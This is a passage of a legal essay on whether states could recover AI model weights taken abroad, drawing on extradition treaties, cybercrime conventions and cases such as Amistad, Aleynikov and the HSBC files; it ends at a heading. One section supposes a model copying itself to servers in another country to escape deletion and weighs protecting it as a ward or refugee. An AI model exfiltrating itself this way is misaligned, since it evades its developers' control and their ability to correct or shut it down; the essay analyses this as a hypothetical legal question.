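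The newer United Nations Convention against Cybercrime, which states began signing in Hanoi in October 2025, goes further. The text in the Council of the European Union's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* (2025) defines property as "assets of every kind, whether corporeal or incorporeal" and expressly includes virtual assets. Its separate definition of electronic data easily covers model weights. The company's lawyers would argue that the weights are both data and an asset because they are valuable. The sheltering state would accept that they are data but dispute that they are an asset.

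The convention's list of reasons for refusing mutual assistance does not include political offences. This omission changes less than it seems to, because a state may still refuse assistance in order to protect its essential interests, or because its own law would forbid the same action in a domestic case. A law against seizing protected models would meet the second condition. The convention's discrimination clause covers both mutual assistance and extradition. For extradition, the convention also leaves existing treaties and their political offence exceptions in place.

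Of the mutual assistance provisions discussed here, Article 52 comes closest to giving the company the return it wants. When a state has confiscated the proceeds of a crime at another state's request, it must give "priority consideration" to returning them so that they can go to their earlier legitimate owners. The state only has to consider return, and only as far as its domestic law permits. The duty also arises only at the end of a long process. A court in the sheltering state would first have to confiscate the weights. Confiscation means permanently depriving someone of property, and the law the court applies does not treat the weights as property.

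These rules may not apply to the engineer's offence. The duties on confiscation cover the crimes that the convention lists, and theft of trade secrets is not among them. Illegal access is listed, but it requires access "without right", so an engineer who was allowed to open the file has much the same defence as under *Van Buren*. The listed offence of computer theft requires that the victim lose property and that the offender dishonestly seek a gain, but the company still has its original and the engineer may not have sought a gain. For other serious crimes, meaning those punishable by at least four years in prison, the convention provides only for sharing electronic evidence.

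One provision that could help both sides lets a state ask another to preserve stored data for at least 60 days while it prepares a fuller request, with narrow grounds for refusal. The Budapest Convention already offers something similar. A sheltering state that forbids the deletion of models would be unlikely to object to an order to preserve one. The order would keep the engineer's copy available for comparison, but it would not by itself stop anyone from making more copies.

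The UN convention currently binds no country. Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, reported on 4 December that 96 countries had signed it but only three of the 40 needed for it to enter into force had ratified it. The Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* lists the three as Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam. The United States has not signed, so an American request for weights could not rely on the convention even if it were in force.

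### Hijacked aircraft

States have agreed in treaties to treat the return of property separately from the surrender of a person. Article 11 of the Tokyo Convention of 1963 covers aircraft unlawfully seized in flight by force or threats. The state where the aircraft lands must let the passengers and crew continue their journey and must return the aircraft and its cargo to "the persons lawfully entitled to possession". Article 9 of the Hague Convention of 1970 repeats the duty and adds that the state must act without delay.

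Under both articles, the duty to return the plane does not depend on what happens to the hijacker. The Tokyo Convention creates no duty to extradite. Under the Hague Convention, a state may refuse extradition on any ground its law and treaties allow, but it must then submit the case to its own prosecutors. A court could therefore refuse to extradite a crew like the one in *Kavić* while the government returned the plane.

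The requesting state would like this rule to apply to weights, but the two conventions cover aircraft and their cargo, and a treaty duty does not extend to a different kind of object just because the situations look alike. The rule also depended on agreement among governments that is missing for weights. Any country with an airline could be the next victim, registers show where each aircraft belongs, and no government thought hijackers should keep an airliner.

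The conventions may give the sheltering state an argument, because they have states return the aircraft to its owner but let the passengers continue their journey. A state that regards a model as a mind would compare the weights to a passenger and the company's storage drive to the aircraft. It could then move the model to another drive and return the company's drive.

Both conventions exclude military aircraft, so they did not apply when the Soviet pilot Viktor Belenko flew a MiG-25 fighter to Hakodate, Japan, in September 1976 and asked for asylum in the United States. The Soviet Union demanded the return of both the pilot and the aircraft. Belenko went to the United States. Japanese and American specialists took the MiG apart and examined it, and Japan returned it in crates that November.

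### The HSBC files

The client data that Hervé Falciani took from HSBC's private bank in Geneva is a closer parallel to the weights, because a file can be returned to its owner while a copy stays where it is. Falciani, a computer specialist at the bank, took the data in 2006 and 2007, according to Swissinfo's *France to hand over stolen HSBC data*. Swiss investigators suspected that he had tried to sell it to banks in Lebanon, while he has presented himself as a whistleblower.

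ICIJ's *Whistleblower?* recounts that Swiss federal police handcuffed him on 22 December 2008, seized his computer, searched his home and questioned him for hours. They released him on condition that he return the next day. Instead, he rented a car, collected his wife and daughter, and drove to France. Although the police had seized his computer, he still had access to the bank's data, and in France he began downloading vast amounts of it.

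French tax authorities received five DVDs of the files that same month, Swissinfo reports. Switzerland had asked for a search to recover the files, and in January 2009 French authorities acted on its warrant and seized the data at Falciani's home in France. This gave French investigators another set of the files. After decrypting them, officials identified 127,000 accounts belonging to 79,000 people, according to The Local. The French then used the information to investigate tax evasion, and prosecutors opened an inquiry into money laundering.

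The requesting state in the example case should expect the same risk. If the sheltering state agrees to seize the weights but then does not return them, the main result may be that a foreign government holds a model that only one engineer held before.

Switzerland demanded the data and put pressure on France by suspending ratification of a new tax agreement. In December 2009 the prosecutor in Aix-en-Provence agreed to hand over the data. According to a ministry spokesman quoted in City A.M.'s *France to return Swiss HSBC private bank data*, the judges had confirmed with the justice minister, Michèle Alliot-Marie, that nothing prevented this. Asked the next day whether France would still use the data, the budget minister, Éric Woerth, replied, "Of course they can be used," according to International Business Times' *France says will keep using stolen Swiss bank tax data*.

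He was right, because France had made copies. At the handover, a justice ministry spokesman said that Switzerland had received the documents it requested, but that France would keep copies and in some cases the originals for its own investigation (Swissinfo, *France gives back stolen HSBC bank data*). The 1959 convention did not require France to give up the information it had already obtained. It allows a state to delay handing over items it needs for its own pending criminal proceedings, and to send certified copies of documents unless the other state expressly asks for originals.

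The returned data was still useful to the Swiss. HSBC had insisted that the theft affected only about 100 clients, according to Swissinfo's *French showdown looms over stolen bank data*. According to the Swiss financial regulator FINMA (2010), the Swiss attorney general gave HSBC access in March 2010 to the data France had sent, which confirmed that the theft was extensive. FINMA then opened formal proceedings against the bank. An AI company might likewise learn from a returned file which version of its model the engineer took, and its regulator might ask how the theft had been possible.

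The information could not be made secret again, however. France's finance minister at the time, Christine Lagarde, passed some of it to other countries, and Swissinfo's *HSBC and Falciani* names Greece, India, Britain, Belgium and Argentina as believed recipients. The courts imposed some limits on its use. A French appeals court overturned a decision that had allowed home searches based on the list, though the budget ministry thought the effect was small. Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court ruled that the authorities could not help French tax investigators with a request based on data obtained by breaking Swiss law, as Swissinfo's *Bank data transfer blocked for stolen Falciani files* reported.

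Falciani himself never went back to serve a sentence. Switzerland demanded that France extradite him, but he is a French citizen and France does not extradite its nationals to Switzerland. Switzerland had a better chance in Spain, where police arrested him in 2012. A photograph in The Irish Times' *Whistleblower or opportunist?* shows him at an extradition hearing near Madrid in April 2013. The Spanish court refused the request the following month. In 2015, a Swiss court convicted him in his absence of economic espionage and sentenced him to five years in prison. Spain arrested him again in 2018, but its judges again refused to extradite him. Both refusals rested mainly on dual criminality, not on the political offence exception.

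The Swiss therefore got their documents back from a country that would not extradite Falciani, years before another country's courts considered whether to extradite him. This supports the requesting state's view that the demands for the person and the property are separate. But France could easily cooperate because it wanted the information, which it could keep while returning the files. A sheltering state that wanted to use the weights could likewise return them and keep a copy, and an agent's government might well offer to do so. A state that sincerely regarded the model as a mind could not agree to this, because it would object to what the company might do to the returned copy.

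### The routes compared

The table assumes that the sheltering state has refused to extradite the engineer because it considers the offence political, and that its law forbids people to delete or trade protected models. The results are inferences from the treaty texts.

| Route | What it covers | Effect of calling the offence political | In force? | Likely result for the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
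| European Convention on Extradition, Article 20 | Evidence and fruits of the crime, once the state has agreed to extradite | Ends the claim, because extradition fails | Yes | They stay |
| UN Model Treaty, Article 13 | The same, if the state grants extradition | Ends the claim | Only where two states adopt the wording | They stay |
| 1959 mutual assistance convention | Articles and documents needed as evidence, normally on loan | The state may refuse | Yes | A certified hash, or a refusal based on essential interests |
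| Second Additional Protocol, Article 12 | Stolen articles, including intangible ones, with an undisputed owner | The state may refuse | Yes | Return is possible but optional |
| Budapest Convention | Electronic evidence, and temporary preservation of data | The state may refuse to help | Yes | Preservation, and perhaps evidence, but no return to the owner |
| UN cybercrime convention, Article 52 | Confiscated proceeds of the crimes it lists | No express clause, but essential interests and domestic law have a similar effect | No | At most, "priority consideration" of a return |
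| Tokyo and Hague Conventions | Hijacked civil aircraft and their cargo | None on the duty to return the aircraft | Yes | They do not apply to weights |

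## Whose law decides whether weights are goods or a person?

The requesting state's law normally determines what the company owned when the engineer copied the file, and the sheltering state's law determines what its own courts and officials may do with the copy now. The two laws conflict when a treaty uses a word such as "property" and the states disagree about whether it covers weights. Lawyers use the term "characterisation" for deciding what kind of thing a case concerns.

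The requesting state has a problem even where everyone agrees that a model is not a person, because it is unclear whether a company can own a file of numbers in the way it owns a lorry.

### Goods or information?

Sergey Aleynikov was a programmer at Goldman Sachs, where he worked on software for trading shares in fractions of a second. On his last day at the bank, in June 2009, he uploaded more than 500,000 lines of its source code to a server in Germany. He later downloaded the code at home and took parts of it to Chicago, where a start-up had hired him for over $1 million a year. A jury convicted him of moving stolen goods across state lines and stealing a trade secret, and a judge sentenced him to 97 months in prison.

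In *United States v. Aleynikov* (2012), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, threw out both of Aleynikov's convictions. The stolen-property statute covers "goods, wares, merchandise, securities or money", and the judges held that code sent over a network was purely intangible and so none of these. Aleynikov had not taken physical control of anything or deprived Goldman of the use of its code. He later carried the code on a laptop and a flash drive, but that made no difference because it had to be goods when he stole it. The judges recognized that such code was valuable, but declined to "stretch or update" the statute for the digital age.

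An engineer who uploads weights is in the same position. The court left open whether taking the employer's own disc would be different. A year later, it upheld the conviction of Samarth Agrawal, who had taken trading code from Société Générale (Second Circuit, 2013). According to LexPlug's *United States v. Agrawal*, the judges treated his code as stolen goods because he took it printed on paper. An engineer would not print out a frontier model's weights, but could easily carry them out on a company drive. Taking the drive would probably count as stealing goods under this statute, even though uploading the same file would not.

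The trade-secret conviction failed because the statute then covered only secrets related to a product "produced for or placed in" commerce, and Goldman used its trading system only internally. Gruenstein (2013) recalled commentators' worries that prosecutors could no longer protect companies' secrets. Congress responded within months with the Theft of Trade Secrets Clarification Act of December 2012, which extended the offence to secrets related to a product or service "used in or intended for use in" commerce. That wording should cover a model whether the company sells access to it or only uses it in its own business. But Congress did not change the stolen-property statute, so American law punishes the theft of weights without classifying them as goods.

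Aleynikov's upload was intangible under a federal statute but tangible under New York law. State prosecutors then charged him with making a "tangible reproduction" of secret scientific material, and in 2018 New York's highest court upheld his conviction, reasoning that the copy on the German server physically existed in the hardware.

The requesting state could also argue that the secret itself is property. The US Supreme Court accepted in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property for which the government must pay compensation if it takes them. The ruling supports that argument, but an owner's right to stop others from misusing a secret does not obviously include a right to receive every copy.

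British law gives a requesting state even less help. English courts have long held that information is not property. In *Oxford v Moss* (1979), a student who obtained an exam paper in advance and meant to return it had not stolen the information on it. The UK Parliament's *Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025* may not have changed this. English law traditionally recognised two kinds of personal property: things one can physically possess, and rights one can enforce only in court, such as debts. The Act's single operative section provides only that a thing, digital or not, is not prevented from being property merely because it fits neither category. The Act took effect on 2 December 2025 in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, but not in Scotland.

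The Act does not list the digital things that qualify. The government's factsheet, *Property (Digital Assets Etc.) Bill*, explains that courts will apply the existing tests to each kind of asset they consider, which may include digital files. In the debates collected in Parallel Parliament's *All 6 contributions to the Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025*, however, the justice minister Lord Ponsonby told the House of Lords that pure information, such as a Word document, cannot be property because someone can copy it exactly without affecting the original. Crypto-tokens differ because their design prevents duplication.

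By that reasoning, weights are closer to the Word document than to a crypto-token. IRIS Merlin, a European database of media law, lists exclusive control and "rivalrousness" among the tests for property. It defines rivalrousness as being desirable or wanted, but the term usually means that one person's use of a thing interferes with another's. The engineer's copy does not stop the company from running its own. The company could answer that it had exclusive control while the weights were secret, and that this control was most of their value. An English judge would probably accept that as a reason to protect the weights as confidential information, but not to call them property.

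A sheltering state could therefore refuse to treat the weights as stolen goods by citing the requesting state's own judges and ministers, without any theory about AI minds.

### The ship, the cargo and the captives

In 1841, the US Supreme Court had to decide whether human beings were "merchandise" that a treaty required the United States to return. As with Hackett and Anderson, the comparison with model weights is only about the structure of the legal argument.

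In June 1839 the Spanish schooner *Amistad* left Havana for another Cuban port with 53 Africans whom two Spaniards, José Ruiz and Pedro Montez, claimed as their slaves. The captives revolted, killed the captain, Ramón Ferrer, and ordered Ruiz and Montez to steer for Africa. At night the two men steered towards America instead, and after two months the ship reached Long Island. Lieutenant Thomas Gedney of the US Navy seized it and took it to Connecticut with everyone on board.

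Spain claimed the ship, the cargo and the captives, and the American government supported the claim in court. It relied mainly on Article 9 of a 1795 treaty, which covered "all ships and merchandise, of what nature soever" rescued from pirates or robbers on the high seas. Each country had to restore them to the true owner once the owner had proved title. Justice Joseph Story's opinion, which Justia reproduces, set out three things that the claimants had to establish:

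- the captives were merchandise in the sense of the treaty;
- someone had rescued them at sea from pirates or robbers, which in this case could only mean that the captives were themselves the pirates and robbers;
- Ruiz and Montez were the true owners and had proved it.

Story used Spanish law, not American law, to decide what was merchandise, a point often missed by people who remember the case as a victory for American liberty. He wrote that "the laws of Spain would seem to furnish the proper rule of interpretation". If the captives had lawfully been slaves under those laws, he saw no reason why they should not count as merchandise and go back to the claimants.

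The captives went free because Spanish law made them free. Spain had abolished the African slave trade and declared free any Africans brought into its dominions by that trade. Slave traders had kidnapped these people in Africa and shipped them illegally to Cuba, and Ruiz and Montez knew this when they bought them, so the two men had no title. The captives were also not robbers, since they were free people trying to get home. The National Archives' *Teaching With Documents* notes that the opinion upheld only a right to resist "unlawful" slavery.

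Nobody disputed that the ship and cargo belonged to Spanish subjects. Both went back to their owners, less a third of their value, which Gedney and his crew received as a reward for saving them. The trial court had also found that Antonio, a boy whom Captain Ferrer had held as a slave, was Ferrer's property under Spanish law, and ordered his return to the captain's heirs. Nobody appealed against that order, so Story left it in place. Antonio avoided it by escaping to Canada.

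This case helps a requesting state whose law clearly treats weights as property. A court that followed Story would characterise the weights by that state's law, whatever the court's own parliament thought about AI minds, and the weights would be in Antonio's position. This approach had already led the same court, in *The Antelope* (1825), to recognise Spanish claims to some of the Africans from a captured slave ship, and a few dozen of them were enslaved as a result.

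Story's remark about Spanish law was not strictly necessary to the result, because the claimants also lost on the other two conditions. A later court could therefore treat it as persuasive but not binding. Under Story's approach, a requesting state must also contend with the weaknesses in its own law. Spain lost because its own decrees contradicted its claim, and an American government that demanded weights as stolen "goods" would have to explain *Aleynikov*.

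The American government also argued, through Attorney General Henry Gilpin, that the Spanish governor of Cuba had signed papers describing the captives as property, and that any fraud was for Spain's courts to correct. A requesting state would similarly argue that the sheltering state should return the weights and let the requesting state's judges decide whether anyone may own them. Story rejected Gilpin's argument. He held that official papers were evidence of title, but that proof of fraud invalidated them and American judges could examine that proof.

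A judge in the sheltering state could therefore apply the requesting state's law and still examine whether the company fully owns the weights. A partner that helped develop the model might own part of it, for example. Evidence that the company trained the model on pirated books would probably do less to undermine its ownership. The books' authors might have a claim against the company, but the piracy would not make the model free in the way that the illegality of the slave trade made the *Amistad* captives free.

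One passage of the opinion favours the sheltering state. If the captives were free, Story wrote, the treaty could not bind them, and the United States had to respect their rights as much as those of Spanish subjects. Such a conflict called for "the eternal principles of justice and international law". But Story was supposing that the captives were not slaves, and Spanish law had already established that they were not. A sheltering state that wanted to apply the passage to a model would have to rely on its own law to establish that the model was not property.

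### When local law takes over

In most countries, ownership of a movable thing depends on the law of the place where it was when the event that supposedly changed its ownership occurred. The thing's present location in a sheltering state is therefore not enough to make that state's law apply. In *Winkworth v Christie's* (1980), a buyer in Italy bought Japanese works of art that had been stolen from an English collector, then sent them to London for auction. The English court applied Italian law to the sale, although the objects were in England before and after it.

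If the engineer made the copy in the requesting state and carried it abroad, the company kept any title it had in the copy under that state's law. Ending that title would take a further event in the sheltering state, such as a sale.

A sheltering state could provide by statute that ownership of a model ends when the model reaches its territory. English judges reached a similar result about slavery in *Forbes v Cochrane* (1824), in which a British merchant sued two naval commanders because people he held as slaves in Spanish Florida had escaped to British warships. The judges held that his right over them depended on the law of Florida and had ended when they came on board. This is close to the opposite of Story's approach, although no treaty required their return.

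If the weights were uploaded, the copy on a server in the sheltering state never existed anywhere else, so local law might govern its ownership from the start. The company would reply that courts developed the rule for paintings and cattle, and that its claim is about the misuse of a secret. No court has decided where weights are located for this purpose.

The sheltering state's judges could also refuse to apply the foreign law because it offends their own public policy. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq seized ten Kuwaiti airliners and decreed that they belonged to its state airline. The aircraft were in Iraq, so Iraqi law would normally have governed their ownership, but in 2002 the House of Lords refused to recognise the decree because it was a flagrant breach of international law. A law that treats model weights as property breaches no international rule, so the decision gives the sheltering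 state little support.

Judges also use public policy to protect basic local values, but usually set a high standard. The American judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote in 1918 that a court should reject a foreign right only if it violated a fundamental principle of justice, a prevalent conception of good morals or "some deep-rooted tradition of the common weal". A recent statute on AI minds would be hard to describe as a deep-rooted tradition. A parliament can avoid this difficulty by stating that the statute applies regardless of foreign law, and its own courts would then usually follow it.

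### Can a state plead its own law?

The requesting state's standard reply is Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), under which a state "may not invoke the provisions of its internal law" to justify failing to perform a treaty. The International Court of Justice applied this rule in 2012, when it held that Senegal had to prosecute or extradite Hissène Habré, the former president of Chad, and could not excuse its delay by pointing to gaps in its own legislation.

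The reply does not work where the treaty itself defers to domestic law, as Article 20 of the European Convention on Extradition does, because a state that relies on such a clause is performing the treaty. In *Djibouti v. France*, the treaty required France to carry out requests in the manner its law provided. The International Court of Justice held that Article 27 did not apply to a state that invoked its law to perform the treaty according to its terms.

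The clause in the French case mainly concerned procedure. Article 20 is worded more broadly, because it affects whether the state must hand over the property at all. This makes it even harder for the requesting state to rely on Article 27, but the sheltering state must still act in good faith. It would have trouble showing good faith if its parliament passed its first law on AI minds a week after the request arrived and the law covered only this model.

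A treaty's reference to domestic law does not let a state redefine the treaty's terms. If the United Nations cybercrime convention were in force between the two states, the sheltering state could not remove weights from the convention's broad definition of property by passing a statute. To refuse a request, it would have to rely on one of the convention's grounds for refusal.

Article 27 is more useful to the requesting state under world trade law. Article 39 of the TRIPS Agreement, the World Trade Organization's treaty on intellectual property, requires members to let people and companies stop others from dishonestly acquiring or using their valuable secrets. It contains no exception for a secret that a member regards as a mind. A sheltering state that left the company with no remedy would probably breach Article 39, and Article 27 would prevent it from pleading its own statute in defence.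 But the state could largely comply by banning all commercial use or transfer of the weights, without sending them back.

### A temple goes to court

States often recognise legal persons that exist only under foreign law, as when a foreign company sues. In *Bumper Development v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (1991), the English Court of Appeal recognised a ruined Hindu temple as one such person.

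In 1976 a labourer in Tamil Nadu, in southern India, dug up a bronze figure of the dancing god Shiva near a ruined temple. Dealers brought it to London, where Bumper Development, a Canadian company, bought it in good faith. The police seized it while it was at the British Museum for conservation. One of the claimants was the temple, which is a legal person under Indian law and can sue through a representative. The judges acknowledged the difficulty of accepting a claimant that was, on one view, "little more than a pile of stones". But they accepted the temple as a claimant, found that doing so was not contrary to English public policy, and upheld its right to the idol.

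The sheltering state could cite this as proof that a court can recognise an unusual kind of legal person from another country. However, the English court was following the law of the place the idol had come from. If the sheltering state did the same, it would follow the requesting state's law, under which the company is a person and the weights may be its property. The temple was also using its personhood to recover a stolen object, as the company wants to do.

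*Bumper* could help the model more in the requesting state's courts. The sheltering state might make models legal persons and appoint a guardian for this one, who could then sue in the requesting state to stop the company from deleting the original. The guardian could argue that the court should respect the model's foreign personhood as the English judges respected the temple's. But the temple had stood in India for centuries, whereas a model trained in California by a Californian company has a much weaker connection with a country that one of its copies only recently reached.

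### Laws against AI personhood

Some American states have tried to prevent such arguments. A 2022 Idaho law bars personhood for artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, inanimate objects and elements of the environment. Utah's 2024 law forbids government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood for AI. If that applies to courts, a Utah judge could not follow *Bumper* and recognise a model as a person because another country's law does. Ohio's House Bill 469, as introduced in September 2025, would go further by declaring AI systems nonsentient and barring them from marrying, owning property or managing companies.

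These laws would help a requesting state show that its law rejects the model's personhood, but they do not show that anyone owns the weights. Utah's list of non-persons also includes the weather and astronomical objects, which nobody owns. The company would still need to establish its title under trade-secret law or some other rule. State laws like these have little bearing on a model taken from a company in a state without such a law.

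### What Argentina proposed

The headline about Argentina inviting AI to free itself concerns a proposed company law. Article 14 of the *Ley General de Sociedades* (Poder Ejecutivo Nacional, 2026), a draft act the Argentine government prepared in May, would create the "Sociedad Automatizada", a company that does business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no human staff for its ordinary operations. The company would have to include "Automatizada" in its name and would be liable with its own assets for harm its systems cause.

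The draft does not make an AI model a person. Under Article 3 the legal person is the company, as with any other company, and Article 1 requires one or more persons to contribute to forming it. *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (The Next Web, 2026) says the bill would let AI agents own and operate a company with no shareholders, which is hard to reconcile with Article 1. It adds that the bill still requires a human who is liable for the company's debts.

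President Javier Milei also justified personhood by reference to assets rather than minds. In the Presidencia de la Nación's *Legal personhood for AI companies* (2026), he answered criticism from the historian Yuval Noah Harari by arguing that personhood gives an organisation a net worth. If an AI-run company cheated him, Milei wrote, he would rather have assets to claim against than no protection.

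The government has since retreated. Patricia Bullrich, who leads its party in the Senate, announced in August 2026 that the bill would require a human or legal person to be responsible for an automated company. El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) concluded that this ruled out a company with no human involvement. The bill was then still in committee.

### A person, a mind and something nobody can own

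Legal personality is the ability to hold rights and duties, such as owning property, making contracts and suing. Protection as a mind limits what others may do to a being because it may be able to suffer or have interests of its own. Critics of the Argentine plan have sometimes confused the two. ECIJA's *Milei's proposal for companies without human staff* (2026), which introduces an article by Mauricio París, objects to giving full legal personality to entities that lack consciousness and the capacity to suffer, but companies already have legal personality and lack both.

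A company is a legal person but lacks that protection, so its shareholders may sell it or close it down. The law usually protects animals without treating them as legal persons. The German Civil Code provides that animals are not things, but applies the rules on things to them, with any necessary changes, unless another law provides otherwise. The owner of a stolen dog in Germany can therefore demand it back.

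The sheltering state's law in the example case forbids people to delete or trade models. That alone would make the model like a dog, which the law protects but still treats as property. The company could remain the file's owner and ask for its return, even though it could not delete or sell the file in that country. A judge might hesitate to return the model out of concern for its treatment, as with a dog whose owner had announced a plan to put it down, but that concern would not call the company's title into question.

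If the engineer had taken the weights from an Argentine automated company, the victim would be a legal person that the stolen model had been running. The company's legal personality would give it standing to demand the weights back as its asset, but would not free the model from ownership.

To defeat the company's claim of ownership, the sheltering state needs a rule that nobody can own a model, but it does not have to make the model a person. English law, for example, has long held that nobody owns a human corpse, with some exceptions, even though a corpse has no rights. Legal personality would also let a guardian go to court in the model's name.

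## What if the model removed itself?

In the third version of the example case, the model copied itself to computers in the sheltering state and no human took anything. The requesting state wants the copy back, and by that state's account the copy is both the thief and the stolen property. No court has received such a request, so the conclusions below about the model are inferences from treaty texts and from cases about people and companies.

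### The trouble with calling it a fugitive

The European Convention on Extradition obliges states to surrender "all persons" whom the other state is prosecuting, and the United Nations Model Treaty similarly covers "any person". A requesting state that used either text to ask for the model would run into a problem:

1. Extradition treaties provide for the surrender of persons accused of offences.
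2. The requesting state asks for the model under such a treaty.
3. It therefore treats the model as a person who can commit an offence.
4. Its claim to the weights depends on the model being the company's property and not a person.
5. It must give up one of these positions or maintain that a person can be property.

The sheltering state makes trouble for itself if it replies that the offence was political:

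1. The political offence exception protects someone accused of a political crime.
2. The sheltering state invokes it for the model.
3. It therefore accepts that the model can commit crimes, and can do so for political reasons.
4. Its law protects the model as a mind that may be able to suffer, which does not require any capacity for guilt.
5. It has conceded more than it needed to, and if its judges find that the offence was not political, the concession helps the other side.

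The sheltering state's reply is unwise but consistent. The requesting state's position is contradictory, although its lawyers could try to avoid this by arguing in the alternative that the model should be extradited if it is a person and returned if it is a thing. Lawyers often argue this way in civil suits. But an extradition request must include an arrest warrant or its equivalent and the law that the accused allegedly broke, so the requesting state's own law must already treat models as possible offenders. American federal statutes define "person" and "whoever" to include companies as well as individuals, but the definition does not mention software. The sheltering state can also reject both alternatives by answering that the model is a being that cannot commit crimes, or a thing that nobody owns.

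It is also unclear which copy the requesting state would accuse. The company still has the original, and the copy abroad did not exist until the copying was over. If a model committed the offence, it was arguably the original, which is on the company's servers and already within the requesting state's reach. The copy in the sheltering state would then be only the proceeds of the offence, and the requesting state would have no reason to seek its extradition.

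### Persons who were also property

American slave law held that a person could be property. James Madison wrote in *The Federalist* of slaves' "mixed character of persons and of property". In *United States v. Amy* (1859), an enslaved woman accused of stealing a letter from the mail argued that she was not a "person" under the criminal statute. Chief Justice Roger Taney ruled that she was both property and a person, and that she could be punished like anyone else. The comparison with AI models concerns only the structure of the argument.

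Canadian politicians attacked the idea of treating a person as both property and a criminal when they debated Nelson Hackett's surrender in October 1842. The Nelson Hackett Project recounts that William Henry Draper, who later freed John Anderson as chief justice, asked whether a person could commit a crime in a country that counted him as a chattel. Henry John Boulton, quoting John Quincy Adams, asked, "can cattle commit a crime?" Boulton concluded that the government should never surrender anyone who had been a slave, whatever the charge.

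The Detroit lawyer C. H. Stewart mocked the same combination that August, in a letter that the Nelson Hackett Project reproduces. To slaveholders, he wrote, a fugitive was "locomotive property" that committed theft the moment he dared "to steal himself". Hackett's owner accused him of taking the horse, the watch and other goods, and did not ask Canada to treat the escape itself as theft. According to the Nelson Hackett Project's *Charles Stewart*, the goods included £100 in coin.

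Draper's question did not decide Anderson's case. The judges in Toronto assumed that Anderson could commit murder and disagreed about whether he had. They had no reason to doubt his capacity, since everyone involved knew he was a man who could form intentions, and Missouri punished slaves on that basis. The argument is stronger for a model, because a requesting state that describes the model as merely a file has not accepted that it can form a guilty intention.

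The closest historical case to a self-removing model is the revolt on the *Creole* in November 1841. Nineteen enslaved men seized the ship as it carried them and others from Virginia to Louisiana, and took it to Nassau in the Bahamas, where Britain had abolished slavery. The American consul demanded the ship and everyone the owners claimed as cargo. According to the Nelson Hackett Project, British officials told 128 of those on board that they were free to stay, and tried the nineteen for piracy. In April 1842 the court acquitted them because slavery was illegal and they had a right to use force to escape it.

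The British could treat the nineteen as accused persons without endangering their freedom, because a British court applied British law. A sheltering state could likewise offer to try the model in its own courts. But it would first need a law making models criminally responsible, and passing one would make it harder for the state to object to similar laws elsewhere.

### Why a company is never extradited

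A requesting state could avoid the contradiction by making models criminally liable, as many countries have done with companies, but it still would not get the model extradited. In January 2019 American prosecutors announced charges against the Chinese company Huawei and its finance chief, Meng Wanzhou. They asked Canada to extradite Meng, whom police had arrested in Vancouver. Huawei itself answered the charges in New York through its lawyers.

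Courts can fine a company or seize its assets, but they cannot physically hand it over to another country. Extradition treaties are written for an accused who has a body. They provide for arrest and detention, they usually require an offence that carries a prison term, and the rule of speciality gives a surrendered person time to leave the country after the case. A court would therefore very probably read "person" in such a treaty as a human being, even if the same country's criminal code also uses the word for companies.

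Unlike a company, a model can be carried across the border on a drive. But surrender is supposed to move the accused from one country to the other, and sending a file normally leaves the sender with a copy. Unless the sheltering state deleted its own copy, which its law forbids, the model would then be in both countries.

### Asking for the file, or for a human

The requesting state would do better to claim the weights only as property. It could not use the extradition treaty for this, because the duty to hand over property depends on a request to extradite a person. It could ask for mutual legal assistance, but this too normally requires an offence. If the model is a thing and no human was involved, the requesting state may be unable to name a crime that produced the copy, just as nobody has stolen a horse that wanders onto a neighbour's land.

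Prosecutors can open an investigation without knowing who was responsible, so they might obtain evidence while looking for a human offender. The company's civil claim doesn't require an offender. The owner of a stray horse can demand it back from a neighbour without accusing anyone of theft, and the company could likewise sue whoever keeps the copy, provided that local law lets it own or control the weights.

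The requesting state could also look for a human accomplice. Under a common rule of criminal law, someone who uses a small child or a trained dog to steal is guilty of the theft, although the child or dog is not. Prosecutors could apply this rule to an employee who deliberately set the model to copy itself out. They would not have to take a position on whether the model is a person, and the case would then be much like the engineer's.

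Theft and computer intrusion generally require intent or knowledge, so an employee whose careless experiment let the model remove itself may have broken company rules or a safety law without committing either crime. If the only people who knowingly helped were in the sheltering state, they may be its nationals, and it may refuse to extradite them.

### Protecting the model as a ward

It would be simpler for the sheltering state to protect the model without calling it an offender. In England a child under ten cannot commit a crime, so an English court would not extradite a nine-year-old for theft, however serious, and would not need to decide whether the theft was political. A statute could give models the same immunity and provide for a guardian to speak for them.

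Calling the model a ward does not guarantee that it stays, however. Under the 1980 Hague Convention on child abduction, courts must normally return a wrongfully removed child to the country where the child lived, although the child is neither an offender nor property. The convention does not cover models, but a requesting state could argue by analogy that the company is the model's proper guardian, though this claim would be weak if the company planned to delete the model. The sheltering state could invoke similar exceptions to those in the convention, which allow a court to refuse if return would put the child at grave risk of harm or if a sufficiently mature child objects.

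Treating the model like an animal would also avoid the question of guilt, but the company would still own the model, as with the stolen dog in Germany.

### Could the model be a refugee?

A sheltering state might prefer to say that it has granted the model asylum. The main treaty is the 1951 Refugee Convention, which a 1967 protocol extended beyond its original limits of date and place. Under the text in UNHCR's *Convention and Protocol Relating to the Status of Refugees*, published by the UN refugee agency, a refugee is a person who

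- is outside the country of their nationality or, if they have none, the country where they used to live;
- has a well-founded fear of persecution because of their race, religion, nationality, political opinions or social group;
- cannot return to that country or seek its protection, or is unwilling to because of that fear.

Article 33 forbids states from returning a refugee to a territory where their life or freedom would be threatened for one of those reasons. A state can comply by sending a refugee to a safe third country, because the article does not give anyone a right to enter or stay in a particular country.

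The Convention uses the word "person", but it was written for human beings. Its preamble begins from the principle that "human beings shall enjoy fundamental rights and freedoms", and its articles cover marriage, elementary schooling, housing and rationing. Under the ordinary rules of interpretation, the preamble and the other articles help determine what a word means. Companies are persons in many legal systems, and hostile governments seize them, but states do not treat a company as a refugee.

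A guardian could argue that courts sometimes let the meaning of broad treaty words develop over time. That argument is more persuasive for extending a word to new examples of what the drafters had in mind, such as a newly recognised social group, than for adding a different kind of being. The model would also fit the rest of the definition badly. A company that deletes a model because it is obsolete or dangerous does not do so because of its opinions, and the original model has never left the country.

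### Serious non-political crimes

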